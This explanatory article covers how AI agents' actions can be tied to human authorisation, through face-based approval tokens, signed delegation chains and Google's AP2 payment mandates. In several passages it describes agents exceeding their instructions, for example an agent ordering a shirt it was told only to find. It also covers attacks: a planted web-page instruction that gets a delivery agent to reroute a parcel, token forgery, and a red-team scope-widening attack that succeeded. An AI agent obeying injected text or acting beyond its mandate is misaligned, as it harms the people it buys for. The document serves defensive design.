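Proof-of-personhood credentials are designed to reveal less. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, for example by examining an identity document or scanning an iris. The holder can then show a website that they have a credential, without revealing which one, by using a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. The proof can also produce a code that is the same each time the person visits that site but different on every other site, so the site can spot a second account opened by the same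 person.

A personhood credential isn't tied to an agent unless the holder also uses it to approve the agent's key. If they do, the site learns that one real person is behind the agent. That helps a ticket seller that wants to stop one buyer from running a thousand agents. A thief can use a stolen credential just as they could use a stolen key. People who sell their credentials are harder to stop. Lee, who lent his name to a stranger for $50, could sell his credential too. But the buyer would get only one identity from him, so they would need a thousand sellers to run a thousand agents.

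### BIND: approving with a face

A signature can't show who was holding the phone. BIND, the scheme from Benjamin and colleagues, tries to solve this problem by using Ana's face to make the token. An identity service stores a template of her face, a string of bits computed when she enrolled. A token service gives agents the credentials they use to act.

To begin, the agent works out what permissions it needs and presents its ID, $a$, and the scope, $s$, to Ana. Her device joins the two, encrypts them with the token service's public key and feeds the result to an error-correcting code. Such a code adds redundant bits to a message so that a decoder can repair it if some bits change. The output is called a codeword:

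$$A = \mathrm{Encode}\big(\mathrm{Encrypt}_{\text{token service}}(a \,\|\, s)\big)$$

The device then takes a new picture of Ana's face and converts it into a string of bits, $\tilde b$, as long as the codeword. It combines the two strings with XOR (written $\oplus$), which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ:

$$S = \tilde b \oplus A$$

The finished delegation token, which Ana's device gives to the agent, also contains her user ID, $u$, encrypted for the identity service, and a hash, $H$, of the encrypted agent ID and scope:

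$$D = \big[\,S \,\|\, \mathrm{Encrypt}_{\text{identity service}}(u) \,\|\, H\,\big]$$

When the agent wants to act, the identity service decrypts the user ID, finds Ana's stored template, $b$, and combines it with $S$:

$$b \oplus S = (b \oplus \tilde b) \oplus A$$

Two pictures of the same face produce similar bits, so $b \oplus \tilde b$ is mostly zeros. This leaves the codeword with some errors, which the decoder corrects. The identity service checks the result against the hash, logs Ana's ID and passes the recovered text to the token service. The token service decrypts it, reads the agent's ID and scope, and issues a credential for the task.

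A toy six-bit example shows why this works. The message is 10, and the code repeats each bit three times, which gives the codeword 111000. Ana's new picture produces 101101, so $S$ is 010101. Her stored template is 100101, which differs from the new picture in one bit. Combining the template with $S$ gives 110000. The decoder takes a majority vote in each group of three and recovers 10. A stranger's template, say 010110, would give 000011, which decodes to 01, so the hash would not match and the service would refuse the request.

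In the actual system, a 1,024-bit agent token becomes a codeword of 3,072 bits, and the code tolerates errors in roughly 14% of them. Two pictures of the same person can differ by more than that. Benjamin and colleagues therefore add the same random vector to a user's facial features every time, before converting them into bits. This makes any two faces look more alike, including those of strangers, so the amount has to be right. The researchers measure the resemblance between two sets of features by their cosine similarity, $\psi$, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated faces. Adding the vector with strength $\lambda$ changes the similarity to

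$$\frac{\psi + \lambda^2}{1 + \lambda^2}$$

If the system should accept faces down to a similarity of $\psi$, and the code can correct a fraction $\tau$ of the bits, the right strength is

$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{\cos(\pi\tau) - \psi}{1 - \cos(\pi\tau)}}$$

For a tolerance of 14% and a cut-off of 0.2, chosen here for illustration, $\lambda$ is about 2.7, so the random vector is nearly three times as large as the facial features. Decoding should succeed for pairs of pictures above the cut-off and fail for pairs below it.

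Tests of BIND used three sets of photographs. On CFP-FF, which contains frontal views, the best of three face-recognition models accepted 96% of genuine pairs and no false ones, using 1,024-bit agent tokens. With the same settings, that model accepted 93.27% of genuine pairs and 0.12% of false ones on a set with more varied poses and lighting, and 89.16% of genuine pairs and no false ones on the third set. Longer tokens leave room for a more detailed scope but cause more genuine pairs to be rejected. At 4,096 bits, the acceptance rate for genuine pairs on CFP-FF fell to 84.8%.

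The paper reports no false matches, but they could still occur. In its main results, the match rates for the frontal photographs are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests about 500 comparisons of each kind. Finding no false matches in 500 comparisons is consistent with a true false-match rate as high as 0.6%.

A true match rate of 96% means that one genuine approval in 25 fails. If Ana approves 50 orders a month, she can expect about two failures. If a job needs ten separate approvals with a new picture for each, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 34%. Ana may also learn of a failure late, because the identity service compares the faces when the agent presents the token, not when she looks into the camera. If her agent tries to place an order overnight, she may not find out until the next morning that it couldn't. The service could prevent this by testing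 each token immediately and asking for another picture if it fails. Some people would keep failing because their appearance has changed since they enrolled. They would need another way to approve orders, and a thief could target that instead.

### Could Ana deny making the token?

Benjamin and colleagues describe BIND as non-repudiable, meaning that Ana could not credibly deny having approved the agent. They consider three threats. Tampering is when an attacker alters a token on its way to the service, perhaps to widen its scope. Identity spoofing is when an attacker invents a user or agent ID to make a token seem to come from someone trusted. Instance spoofing is when an attacker uses a genuine token for a different agent or user.

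BIND gives some protection against all three. If a token is randomly changed, the decoder either repairs it or fails, and decoding should also fail for a token made with a stranger's face. A genuine token contains the ID of its intended agent, but this stops another agent from using the token only if the token service checks which agent is presenting it. BIND would therefore still need something like a key-bound credential for the agent.

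Apart from Ana's face bits, an attacker would need very little to make a valid token in her name. The two encryption keys are public, anyone can run the error-correcting code and compute the hash, and the attacker would choose the agent and the scope. Ana's user ID is unlikely to be secret.

In BIND's basic design, the identity service stores Ana's face template unencrypted, so it could forge her approval. It could pick any agent and scope, compute the codeword and XOR it with the template. When it later checked this token, the template would cancel out exactly and the codeword would decode without errors. A hacker who copied the database could do the same. A digital signature doesn't have this weakness, because the verifier holds only the public key, which can't be used to sign. The identity service also keeps the log that would serve as evidence against Ana.

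The token service may be able to forge approvals as well, even if Ana has used BIND only once. In one version, it receives the delegation token from the agent, forwards it to the identity service and gets back the recovered text. It can then encode that text to get the codeword $A$ and calculate $S \oplus A$, which is the bit string from Ana's latest picture. Those bits have just passed the identity service's check, so they would also work in a new token with a wider scope.

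An outsider with a good photograph of Ana also needs her transformation key, the set of random numbers, including her random vector, used to convert a face into the right bits. She is supposed to store this key as a second factor. The experiments assume that a thief has it, which is a suitably harsh test. But the false match rate measures only how often a stranger's face passes, and an attacker would use a picture of Ana. The equations don't check that a live person was in front of the camera, and the genuine pairs in the experiments were themselves photographs. The 96% is therefore also a rough estimate of how often an attacker with the key and a photograph of similar quality would succeed.

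The paper's security discussion doesn't resolve these problems. It relies on known properties of the underlying technique, which concern how hard it is to extract the face or the codeword from $S$. These properties don't establish whether someone who already has the face bits could create a false approval. Benjamin and colleagues leave a more rigorous analysis to future work.

Attested capture would guard against a photograph being passed off as a live capture. Secure hardware in Ana's phone would check for a live face and sign a statement that its camera had just captured this image for this agent and scope. The identity service would reject any token without such a statement, and an outside auditor could check the statement too, so neither service could forge an approval unnoticed. Most of the assurance would then come from the phone's signature, but the face match would still add some,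 because it compares the person with the one who enrolled at the identity service. A thief who knows Ana's passcode might be able to add their own face to her phone, but that would not change the face template from her enrolment.

### Approval without understanding

Even a flawless version of BIND would show only that Ana was present and approved a particular scope. South warns that people who face thousands of requests will approve them by reflex. The request may also misstate what the person wanted. In ordinary software, people click buttons and fill in forms, which leaves a clear record of what they chose. An agent may receive a scanned invoice and a spoken instruction, and has to infer how much authority the person has given it.

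In BIND, the agent writes the scope that Ana approves. When she asks for toner for "the new printer", it might present her with "printer toner, up to $300". That seems reasonable, so she approves it by looking into the camera. The agent could then buy cartridges for the old printer and still be within the scope she approved in person. More detailed terms, such as those people sign under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), could include the printer's model number, but Ana would still have to notice if the agent had filled in the wrong one.

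## Keeping the tie when one agent passes work to another

So far Ana's agent has ordered the toner itself. But an agent can also hand part of a job to another agent, often one that a different company runs. Each handover makes it harder to tell what Ana allowed.

Suppose this order involves four delegations. Ana asks her supplies agent for toner. The supplies agent hires a buying agent, which compares prices and places a $280 order with the supplier's sales agent. The sales agent then sends the supplier's delivery agent to the studio. If each agent just logs in to the next, each can check only its neighbour.

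| Step | Who receives the request | What the receiver can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplies agent | Ana's own approval | That the request matches what she wanted |
| 2 | Buying agent | That the supplies agent sent the request | That Ana allowed the purchase |
| 3 | Sales agent | That the buying agent sent the order | That the buying agent works for Ana, and her limit |
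| 4 | Delivery agent | That the sales agent sent the instruction | Everything before the sale, including whether Ana agreed to the address |

To preserve the link, evidence of what Ana approved has to travel with the request, in a form that the agents in the middle can't alter.

### Authority may only shrink

The main rule for such chains is attenuation: an agent may pass on all or part of its authority, but never more than it has. Let $S_i$ be the set of actions that agent number $i$ in the chain may take in Ana's name. Then

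$$S_{i+1} \subseteq S_i$$

Every action open to the next agent must already be open to the agent that hired it.

Ana's supplies agent may buy office supplies for up to $300 and have them delivered to the studio. It lets the buying agent do the same, but only for toner. The sales agent may complete one order for $280, and the delivery agent may bring that order to the studio. Each agent's permissions fall within those of the agent before it, so the delivery agent can't do anything in Ana's name that she didn't allow at the start.

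Now suppose the buying agent tells the sales agent that it may charge Ana up to $450 for toner. A $400 order is in the sales agent's set but not in the buying agent's, which breaks the rule:

$$S_3 \not\subseteq S_2$$

A verifier can catch this only if it compares the two scopes. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a test in which a client and agents for a patient, a hospital and an insurer handled a made-up medical claim. The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, which included changed amounts, substituted recipients and replayed requests. The attack that succeeded added permission to approve the reimbursement to the scope that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent. The path check confirmed that the right agents appeared in the right order, but didn't compare their scopes. The researchers tested this check in isolation,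 and an outsider would also have needed a secret key. Still, the result supports a point in *Bounded Agents* (2026) that recording a delegation chain doesn't by itself limit the permissions passed along it.

Scopes from different companies are hard to compare because, as *AI Identity* notes, services have no shared vocabulary for them. If one company's scope is `create_order` and another's is `purchase.toner`, software can't tell whether one contains the other. The rule also allows an agent to pass on its full scope, even if the next agent needs little of it.

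### The confused deputy

The delivery agent has its own rights as well as those that come from Ana. Its job may require it to be able to reroute any customer's parcel. Suppose the buying agent reads a planted instruction on a web page and asks the delivery agent to send Ana's toner to an address across town. The delivery agent checks whether it has the right to change addresses, finds that it does, and reroutes the parcel.

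The delivery agent is a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its broad rights to do what they have no right to do themselves. It checked its own authority when it should have checked the authority behind the request.

*AI Identity* describes the same risk in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Once an agent logs in to an MCP server, it can use every tool there, and the tools run with the server's own permissions. The remedy is to make each request carry the authority it relies on. This would stop the change of address, but not an overpriced order within Ana's limit.

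### Token exchange

In token exchange, the standard by Jones and colleagues, each agent swaps the token it received for a new one before it calls the next agent. The server can nest the earlier agents inside the new token. When the sales agent calls the delivery agent, the token might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sales-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "buying-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "supplies-agent-01" }
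    }
  }
}
```

The delivery agent can now read the whole route back to Ana. But *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard treats the record of every agent except the current one as information only, and has no rules for preserving or validating the route. The agents also don't sign their own steps, so the delivery agent has to trust the server that issued the last token.

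The standard also doesn't require scopes to narrow at each handoff. An agent requests a scope and the server decides whether to grant it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that the new token can carry a wider scope than an earlier agent in the chain held. A server that checks for this would refuse the request, but the delivery agent can't tell from the token whether the server checked.

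Prasad and colleagues, who work at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase and other companies, propose an extension. In its stricter versions, each agent signs a proof of its own step, and the token carries a running commitment to all the steps so far, so an auditor can check the sequence later. A company can also hide part of the route, for example to keep the delivery agent from learning which buying agent Ana uses. The delivery agent then can't base its decision on the hidden part. A related IETF draft, *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026), would also let recipients check earlier steps without relying only on the latest server.

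### AIP: a token that grows

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes replacing repeated exchanges with a single token to which each agent adds a signed block. Ana's own system would sign the first block, which sets out the original permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Her supplies agent would add a block, signed with its own private key, that names the buying agent, limits it to toner and gives the purpose. The buying agent would do the same for the sales agent.

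The supplier can check every signature with public keys, without asking a central server to approve each delegation. If any block widens the scope, the check fails. Nobody can forge the buying agent's step without that agent's private key.

Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds. They missed an agent delegating too many times and an agent leaving out the purpose because they have no rules on either, so the comparison mainly confirms that AIP has more rules. The 600 attempts are also closer to six tests, because repeating the same attack adds little evidence.

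Checking a token with five delegations took less than a millisecond. In ten runs of a job that two agents shared, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to an average total of about 2.7 seconds. These delays are too small to justify leaving out the signatures.

AIP doesn't stop an attacker who copies a token from using it until it expires. Prakash prefers tokens that last less than an hour over a system for cancelling them. The spending ceiling applies to each token separately and isn't a running total, so it can't enforce a budget that several agents share.

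### Macaroons and CAPMAS

A Macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions but from which nobody can remove one. It relies on HMAC, a way of hashing a message together with a secret key. The issuer computes the first code, $c_0$, from its own secret. Each new restriction then uses the previous code as the key:

$$c_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(\text{secret},\ \text{request number})$$

$$c_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(c_0,\ \text{toner only})$$

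$$c_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(c_1,\ \text{this order only})$$

The buying agent passes on the list of restrictions and $c_2$, but not $c_1$. The sales agent can use $c_2$ to add another restriction. It would need $c_1$ to remove "this order only", and it can't work out $c_1$ from $c_2$. The issuer knows the secret, so it can recompute the codes and check that nobody has altered the list.

Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, use Macaroons to pass permissions between agents. Each agent adds a list, $P_i$, of the permissions it is passing on. A service may perform an action only if it appears on every list:

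$$S_{\text{final}} = P_0 \cap P_1 \cap \dots \cap P_n$$

An agent gains nothing by listing a permission it never received, because the user and every agent in the chain must also be allowed to perform the action. This keeps the delivery agent from becoming a confused deputy, since a buying agent that isn't allowed to reroute parcels can't use the delivery agent's permission to do so. The drawback is that earlier agents need every permission a later agent will use, even if they never use it themselves.

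Prakash objects that any service able to check a Macaroon must hold its secret, and could therefore forge one. Donno and colleagues demonstrated this kind of forgery in their medical chain, which used a shared HMAC key. The hospital's agent, which had the key, raised a payment limit from €120 to €9,000 and computed a new code, which every later check accepted. CAPMAS avoids this by keeping the secret on one central server, which services consult before they act. However, adding a restriction doesn't require a private key, so a malicious agent can write another agent's name into the chain. Veski and colleagues assume that the agents' code is honest, and suggest signatures for settings where it may not be.

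They compared CAPMAS with token exchange on simulated chains of up to 25 delegations, assuming 20 milliseconds for each trip across the network. Token exchange took about twice as long because every delegation needed an extra trip to the server. The difference matters little today because their complete prototype took 10.8 seconds per request on average, and language models accounted for about 10 of those seconds.

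CAPMAS also chooses the first list of permissions automatically. A small language model compares the user's request with descriptions of the available permissions and selects at most ten. On a dataset with 1,217 tools, the selection included everything the task needed for 90.9% of requests, so about one legitimate request in 11 would fail. Of the permissions granted, 75.6% were unnecessary. Raising the cap to 60 increased the success rate to 96.9%, but then 95.4% of the permissions were unnecessary. Agents still get far fewer permissions than the user has, but the unnecessary ones remain as work is passed on unless a later agent removes them.

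### VERA: withdrawing one delegation

Ana may later want to withdraw part of a chain. Suppose her supplies agent and her print agent have both delegated work to the same buying agent, which is finding paper for the print agent, and she withdraws only the supplies agent's delegation. If the system cuts off the buying agent and every agent below it, the paper order stops too. If Ana's agent provider cuts off only the agents in its own records, the supplier's sales agent may keep authority it received only through the withdrawn delegation.

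Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat delegations as arrows in a graph, $G$. An agent is reachable if an unbroken path of valid arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as Ana. When she withdraws an arrow, $e$, the agents that should lose access are those that were reachable before but not afterwards:

$$\mathrm{reach}(G) \setminus \mathrm{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

The buying agent keeps its access because a path through the print agent remains. Each permission needs its own calculation. Otherwise the buying agent could keep buying toner just because the print agent lets it buy paper. If an attacker has taken over the buying agent, Ana should withdraw the agent itself, since removing one arrow would leave it working.

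Simultaneous withdrawals have to be checked together. If Ana withdraws both the supplies agent's and the print agent's delegations, no path to the buying agent remains. But a system that checks each withdrawal separately finds the other path intact each time and leaves the buying agent with full access. Liu and colleagues sampled 39,991 sets of withdrawals on random graphs, and checking them separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets.

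They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a tool for building multi-agent systems. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent still had another valid path, VERA always preserved the agent's access, while cutting off everything below the withdrawn arrow always removed it. Both results follow from how the two rules work, so the test shows that the software applies VERA's rule correctly, not how often the problem arises. There is some evidence that the problem could be common. In 28 LangGraph applications by other developers, 31 of the 47 workflow graphs had a component with more than one parent. VERA doesn't notify the services that need to know about a withdrawal, which is a separate problem.

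*AgentCap* (2026) uses stricter checks. Each agent signs the authority it passes on, and the verifier checks every delegation for revocation each time, without relying on an earlier result.

### Can anyone prove who authorised the fourth step?

In April 2026, *AI Identity* claimed that no deployed protocol could cryptographically prove which human had authorised which agent to take which action at the third or fourth step of a chain. Prakash had already published AIP in March, with working code, so the claim is best read as one about deployment. The mechanisms have reached different stages:

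| Mechanism | Specified | Implemented | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | IETF standard since 2020, without rules for validating a chain | Yes | In use for single delegations |
| AIP | Paper and individual IETF draft, March 2026 | Open-source code in Python and Rust | Part of the JamJet agent software; no use by outside companies reported |
| CAPMAS | Research paper, September 2026 | Python prototype | None reported |
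| VERA | Research paper, August 2026 | Python library and command-line tool | None reported |

*xChk* (2026) is a stronger challenge to the claim. It describes a service that already checks agents' scopes in production. When someone deletes an agent, the service also revokes the agents below it. But the customer's own software supplies the record of the chain, so the record isn't independent proof. The published rule for chains accepts an action if any agent in the chain has permission for it. Read literally, the rule would let the delivery agent use the wider authority of the agents before it.

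On paper, the Agent Passport System, an IETF draft from July, may come closest to meeting the challenge. In Donno and colleagues' comparison, it combines a signed link to the principal, evidence tied to each action, and scopes that narrow over several delegations. Its connection to Agent2Agent, a common protocol for agent communication, is still experimental. Liu and colleagues note that it gives each agent only one parent, so it can't represent Ana's shared buying agent. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) covers only one agent and one gateway, so it would need another component to cover a chain.

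The claim therefore still seems to hold for production systems, although companies may have private ones they haven't described. The cryptography exists, so the remaining gaps are mainly adoption and agreement on a format. Even AIP proves only that a particular key started the chain, so Ana would still need something like her bank's credential to tie that key to her.

Many organisations lack the starting point for such a proof. *AI Identity* cites a 2026 survey in which only 24.4% of organisations could see all communication between their agents, and 45.6% ran agents on shared API keys. When agents share a key, as with the studio's shared service account, nobody can tell which agent took the first step, even if every later agent signs its own step.

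## Mandates as a record of what the agent may do

If the first step in a chain records only that Ana's agent may use her account, no later signature can show what she asked it to do there. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives an example. Someone tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. The shop's records show an order from the customer's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All these records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

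The shop checks the agent's standing access token and accepts the order because the token still permits checkout. The customer may have approved that token weeks ago. The shop can't see today's instruction not to buy, which exists only in the agent provider's system.

A mandate lets the shop check such restrictions. Luitel suggests that the agent provider translate each request into limits that other companies can enforce. For the shirt, the agent might be allowed to search for 15 minutes, but not to buy anything or to authorize another agent to buy. The customer approves the translation, the provider signs it, and the shop checks it before accepting an order. The provider also keeps the customer's original words so an investigator can later tell whether the translation was wrong.

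### The roles in AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is a detailed design for such mandates. Version 0.2, which appears to be the latest, followed in April 2026 and added purchases made while the principal is away. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for secure logins. A FIDO group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing it further, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

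AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles:

| Role | Task | In Ana's order |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, fills the basket and carries out the purchase | Her supplies agent |
| Merchant | Provides the basket and checks that the agent may buy these items | The office supplier |
| Credential provider | Checks that the agent may use a payment method, then releases a payment token | Her digital wallet |
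| Merchant payment processor | Checks that the token belongs to this basket and processes the payment | The supplier's card processor |
| Trusted surface | Shows Ana the mandate and obtains her consent | An approval screen on her phone |

One company can fill several roles. Ana's agent provider might supply the agent, the approval screen and the wallet.

The trusted surface must not use a language model. AP2's designers consider preventing prompt injection infeasible, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker, including the shopping agent that drafts the mandate. If a language model ran the approval screen, planted text could make the screen describe one purchase while Ana signed for another. The merchant, the credential provider and the payment processor may use language models to communicate, but their checks must run in ordinary code with fixed rules.

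### Two mandates, each in two forms

AP2 separates what the agent may buy from how it may pay. Each mandate can be open, stating conditions in advance, or closed, approving one finished transaction.

| | Open mandate | Closed mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate, for the merchant | Acceptable products and shops | One exact basket |
| Payment mandate, for the credential provider, card network and payment processor | Acceptable amounts, payees and cards | One amount, to one payee, from one card |

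If Ana is present, she sees the finished basket on the trusted surface and approves both closed mandates herself, much as in ChatGPT Wallet. If she is away, the purchase works as follows:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates, which include its own public key. The trusted surface shows them to Ana and, once she approves, has them signed.
2. Ana leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs it.
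3. The agent drafts the closed mandates and signs them with its private key. Both contain the hash of the merchant's signed basket.
4. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates, checks them, and releases a payment token.
5. The merchant receives the token with the open and closed checkout mandates. It checks the mandates and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the payment mandates and the token belong to this basket. It then signs a payment receipt, and the merchant signs a checkout receipt.

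The agent's key in the open mandate works like the key in a key-bound token, so a stolen copy of the mandate is useless on its own. But the agent itself can still close the mandate on a bad purchase.

### A $199 shoe under a $200 cap

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a pair of limited-edition shoes. In simplified form, the open payment mandate contains:

```
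{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD", "min": 0, "max": 20000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": ["Demo Merchant"] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "FzLoxb..." }
  ],
  "cnf": "the agent's public key",
  "iat": 1777342357,
  "exp": 1777345957
}
```

The amounts are in cents, so the agent may spend up to $200. The last two numbers give it one hour. The reference is the hash of the open checkout mandate, which permits the agent to buy one pair of a particular shoe, identified by its product number, from Demo Merchant.

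Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a closed payment mandate for 19,900 cents. The credential provider follows the signatures from the open mandate to the agent's key and then to the closed mandate. It confirms that the mandate hasn't expired, that Demo Merchant is on the list of payees, and that

$$0 \le 19{,}900 \le 20{,}000$$

The merchant separately compares the basket's hash with that of the basket it signed, then checks the shop, product number and quantity. Everything matches, so the sale goes ahead. If the merchant had added $5 for delivery, the total would have been $204 and the credential provider would have refused. A different shoe at $150 would have passed the amount check but failed the merchant's product number check.

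The price cap is in the payment mandate, which normally doesn't go to the merchant. That protects the buyer, because a seller who knew about the cap could raise the price to $200. AP2 also lets the agent hide irrelevant parts of a mandate. If the buyer had approved five different shoes, the signed mandate would contain a hash of each entry, with random data added to prevent guessing. The agent would reveal only the entry for the shoe in the basket, and the merchant would check that entry against the hash in the mandate.

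Each receipt contains the hash of a closed mandate and records either success or an error. If the merchant can't evaluate one of the conditions, it can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the purchase in person. In a dispute, an investigator can use the basket's hash to match the checkout records with the payment records. AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep those records or how an investigator can retrieve them.

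### What a mandate can require

Version 0.2 defines ten types of condition, which it calls constraints:

| Constraint | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | Where the agent may shop |
| Line items | Which products it may buy, and how many |
| Allowed payees | Who may receive the money |
| Allowed payment instruments | Which cards or accounts it may use |
| Allowed payment initiation service providers | Which companies may start the payment |
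| Amount range | The size of a single payment |
| Budget | The total across several payments |
| Agent recurrence | How often it may reuse the mandate |
| Execution date | When the payment may take place |
| Reference | Which open checkout mandate the payment belongs to |

Most of these need only a comparison with a number or a list. Line items are harder because one product may meet several requirements. Suppose Ana approves one cartridge that can be black or cyan, and another that must be black. The agent puts one black and one cyan cartridge in the basket. If the merchant's software assigns the black cartridge to the flexible requirement, the cyan one can't meet the other requirement, and the software would wrongly reject the basket. AP2's documentation suggests treating this as a flow problem. Each requirement $i$ can send up to $q_i$ units to the products that satisfy it, and each product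 $j$ can receive up to $n_j$ units, the quantity in the basket. The basket passes if

$$\text{maximum flow} = \sum_i q_i = \sum_j n_j$$

This means some assignment meets every requirement in full with nothing left over. An extra item makes the second sum too large, so the basket fails.

The rule works only if the mandate lists the products. AP2 has no constraint for "office supplies", so Ana would have to approve a list of product numbers or leave out the list and let the agent buy anything within her other limits. In one of AP2's own examples, someone wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The number and price are easy to write down, but "close to the main stage" would have to become a list of acceptable tickets, perhaps before the organiser has published any. A merchant that is unsure can ask the buyer to return and confirm.

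AP2 would stop the agent from buying the unwanted shirt if the shop required a mandate, because the customer never signed one for a purchase. It wouldn't help if the shop also accepted ordinary logins with a saved card, or if the customer had approved a shirt under $30 the day before and that mandate was still valid. AP2 has no mandate that means "don't buy", so a new instruction to only search doesn't cancel the old permission. The documentation recommends the shortest practical expiry time and a way for people to manage their active mandates.

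### What the signature proves

The sample shoe mandates identify the key that signed them as `agent-provider-key-1`. In other words, the shopper's own key signed nothing.

AP2 allows this as one of two arrangements. In the other, an issuer such as a bank gives Ana's wallet a credential tied to her key, and the wallet shows her the mandate and signs it with that key. The verifier relies on the issuer to have chosen a wallet that asks for consent properly, and the same credential works with many agents. When the agent provider signs instead, it shows Ana the mandate in its own app and signs with its own key. This is simpler to set up, but every verifier has to decide which agent providers to trust.

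A signature from the agent provider proves that someone used the provider's key to approve this mandate. The verifier must trust the provider that Ana consented. The signature would look the same if a bug had skipped the approval screen or if the agent had gained access to the key. AP2 requires providers to prevent the agent from using the key without the trusted surface, but a merchant can't check whether they do. If Ana later denies giving permission, the company whose agent may have made the mistake also supplies the evidence that she agreed. BIND's identity service, which could forge an approval from Ana's stored face template, had a similar conflict of interest.

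A key in Ana's own wallet would be better evidence, since her agent provider couldn't sign without it, but it still wouldn't prove that she saw what she was signing. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways in which a valid signature can cover terms that the person never approved. The agent may fill in a missing condition instead of asking, which makes the mandate too broad. The summary on the screen may differ from the signed fields, or an attacker may show the person a harmless request and apply their approval to a different one. The paper lists 48 threats to AP2 and rates eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment.

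### Verifiable Intent and its rivals

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to provide similar evidence. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* describes a tamper-resistant record that links a consumer's identity, the instruction and the agent's action. Consumers, merchants and card issuers can consult it. AP2 sets out the steps for authorising a purchase, and Verifiable Intent can record that authorisation. Verifiable Intent can also work with other protocols, wallets and payment networks. It shows each company only the information that company needs.

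Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, classify Verifiable Intent as an audit tool that can help settle a dispute but can't prevent a payment. That seems slightly too narrow, because Verifiable Intent also gives merchants information they can use to request another confirmation before completing an autonomous purchase. Mastercard plans to add verifiable credentials later, which would make the consumer's authorisation easier to check cryptographically and to use with different services. As with AP2, merchants therefore have reason to ask whose key signed the record.

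Other companies are building their own versions. American Express published its Intent Intelligence framework on 13 October. The customer approves an instruction, and the system creates a token as proof. The agent exchanges this token for a payment credential, so the card issuer can learn before the purchase what the customer wanted. The framework had no live integrations at launch, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, is developing a way for merchants, banks and networks to share what a consumer authorised. EMVCo has released a draft for comment.

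Companies have taken some steps towards a common format. Mastercard gave Verifiable Intent to the same FIDO group that received AP2. But in September, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the industry still had to establish open standards. According to Luitel, a US Senate bill introduced in July would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that a person delegated authority to an agent.

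### A holiday that passes every check

None of these records shows whether a purchase was a good idea. Wagman's $5,000 family holiday went wrong in four ways, even though the family had authorised every payment. Suppose the family had signed an AP2 mandate that limited the amount and the payees. It would have caught none of them, and the remaining constraints would have helped only a little:

| What went wrong | Existing AP2 constraints | A possible new constraint |
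|---|---|---|
| Flights on the wrong weekend | None for travel dates, since "execution date" limits when the payment takes place | The travel dates must match those the family approved |
| Nonrefundable tickets | None | Ask before buying anything nonrefundable |
| A hotel 40 minutes from the beach | None, unless the family approves specific hotels in advance | The hotel must be within a set distance of a named beach |
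| No checked bags | Line items, if the airline lists bags as separate products | The fare must include a set number of bags |

Wagman argues that mandates should record the family's priorities, the trade-offs it accepts or rejects, and the situations in which the agent has to ask, as well as price, timing and product details. The merchant's agent, the payment provider and anyone who later judges a dispute should be able to check the relevant terms without reading all of the family's private instructions.

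Several of these terms would fit into AP2, which lets companies define new constraints. Each new constraint needs a unique name, a data format and exact rules for evaluating it. A refund rule could be simple if airlines marked every fare as refundable or not. In the sample shoe purchase, the merchant's signed basket already includes a 30-day return policy, but none of the ten constraints uses it.

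Adding constraints creates a compatibility problem. Under AP2's rules, a constraint that the verifier doesn't recognise counts as failed. This is safer than ignoring the constraint, but a family with a detailed mandate might find few airlines that could accept it. Their agent would have to keep asking for approval, or the family would have to drop the terms that made the mandate useful.

Priorities and trade-offs are harder to check. A limit concerns one purchase, $x$, and ordinary code can decide whether $x$ meets it. A preference also concerns the options that the agent rejected. If $A$ is the set of available holidays, a rule to choose the best one requires

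$$x \succeq y \quad \text{for every } y \in A$$

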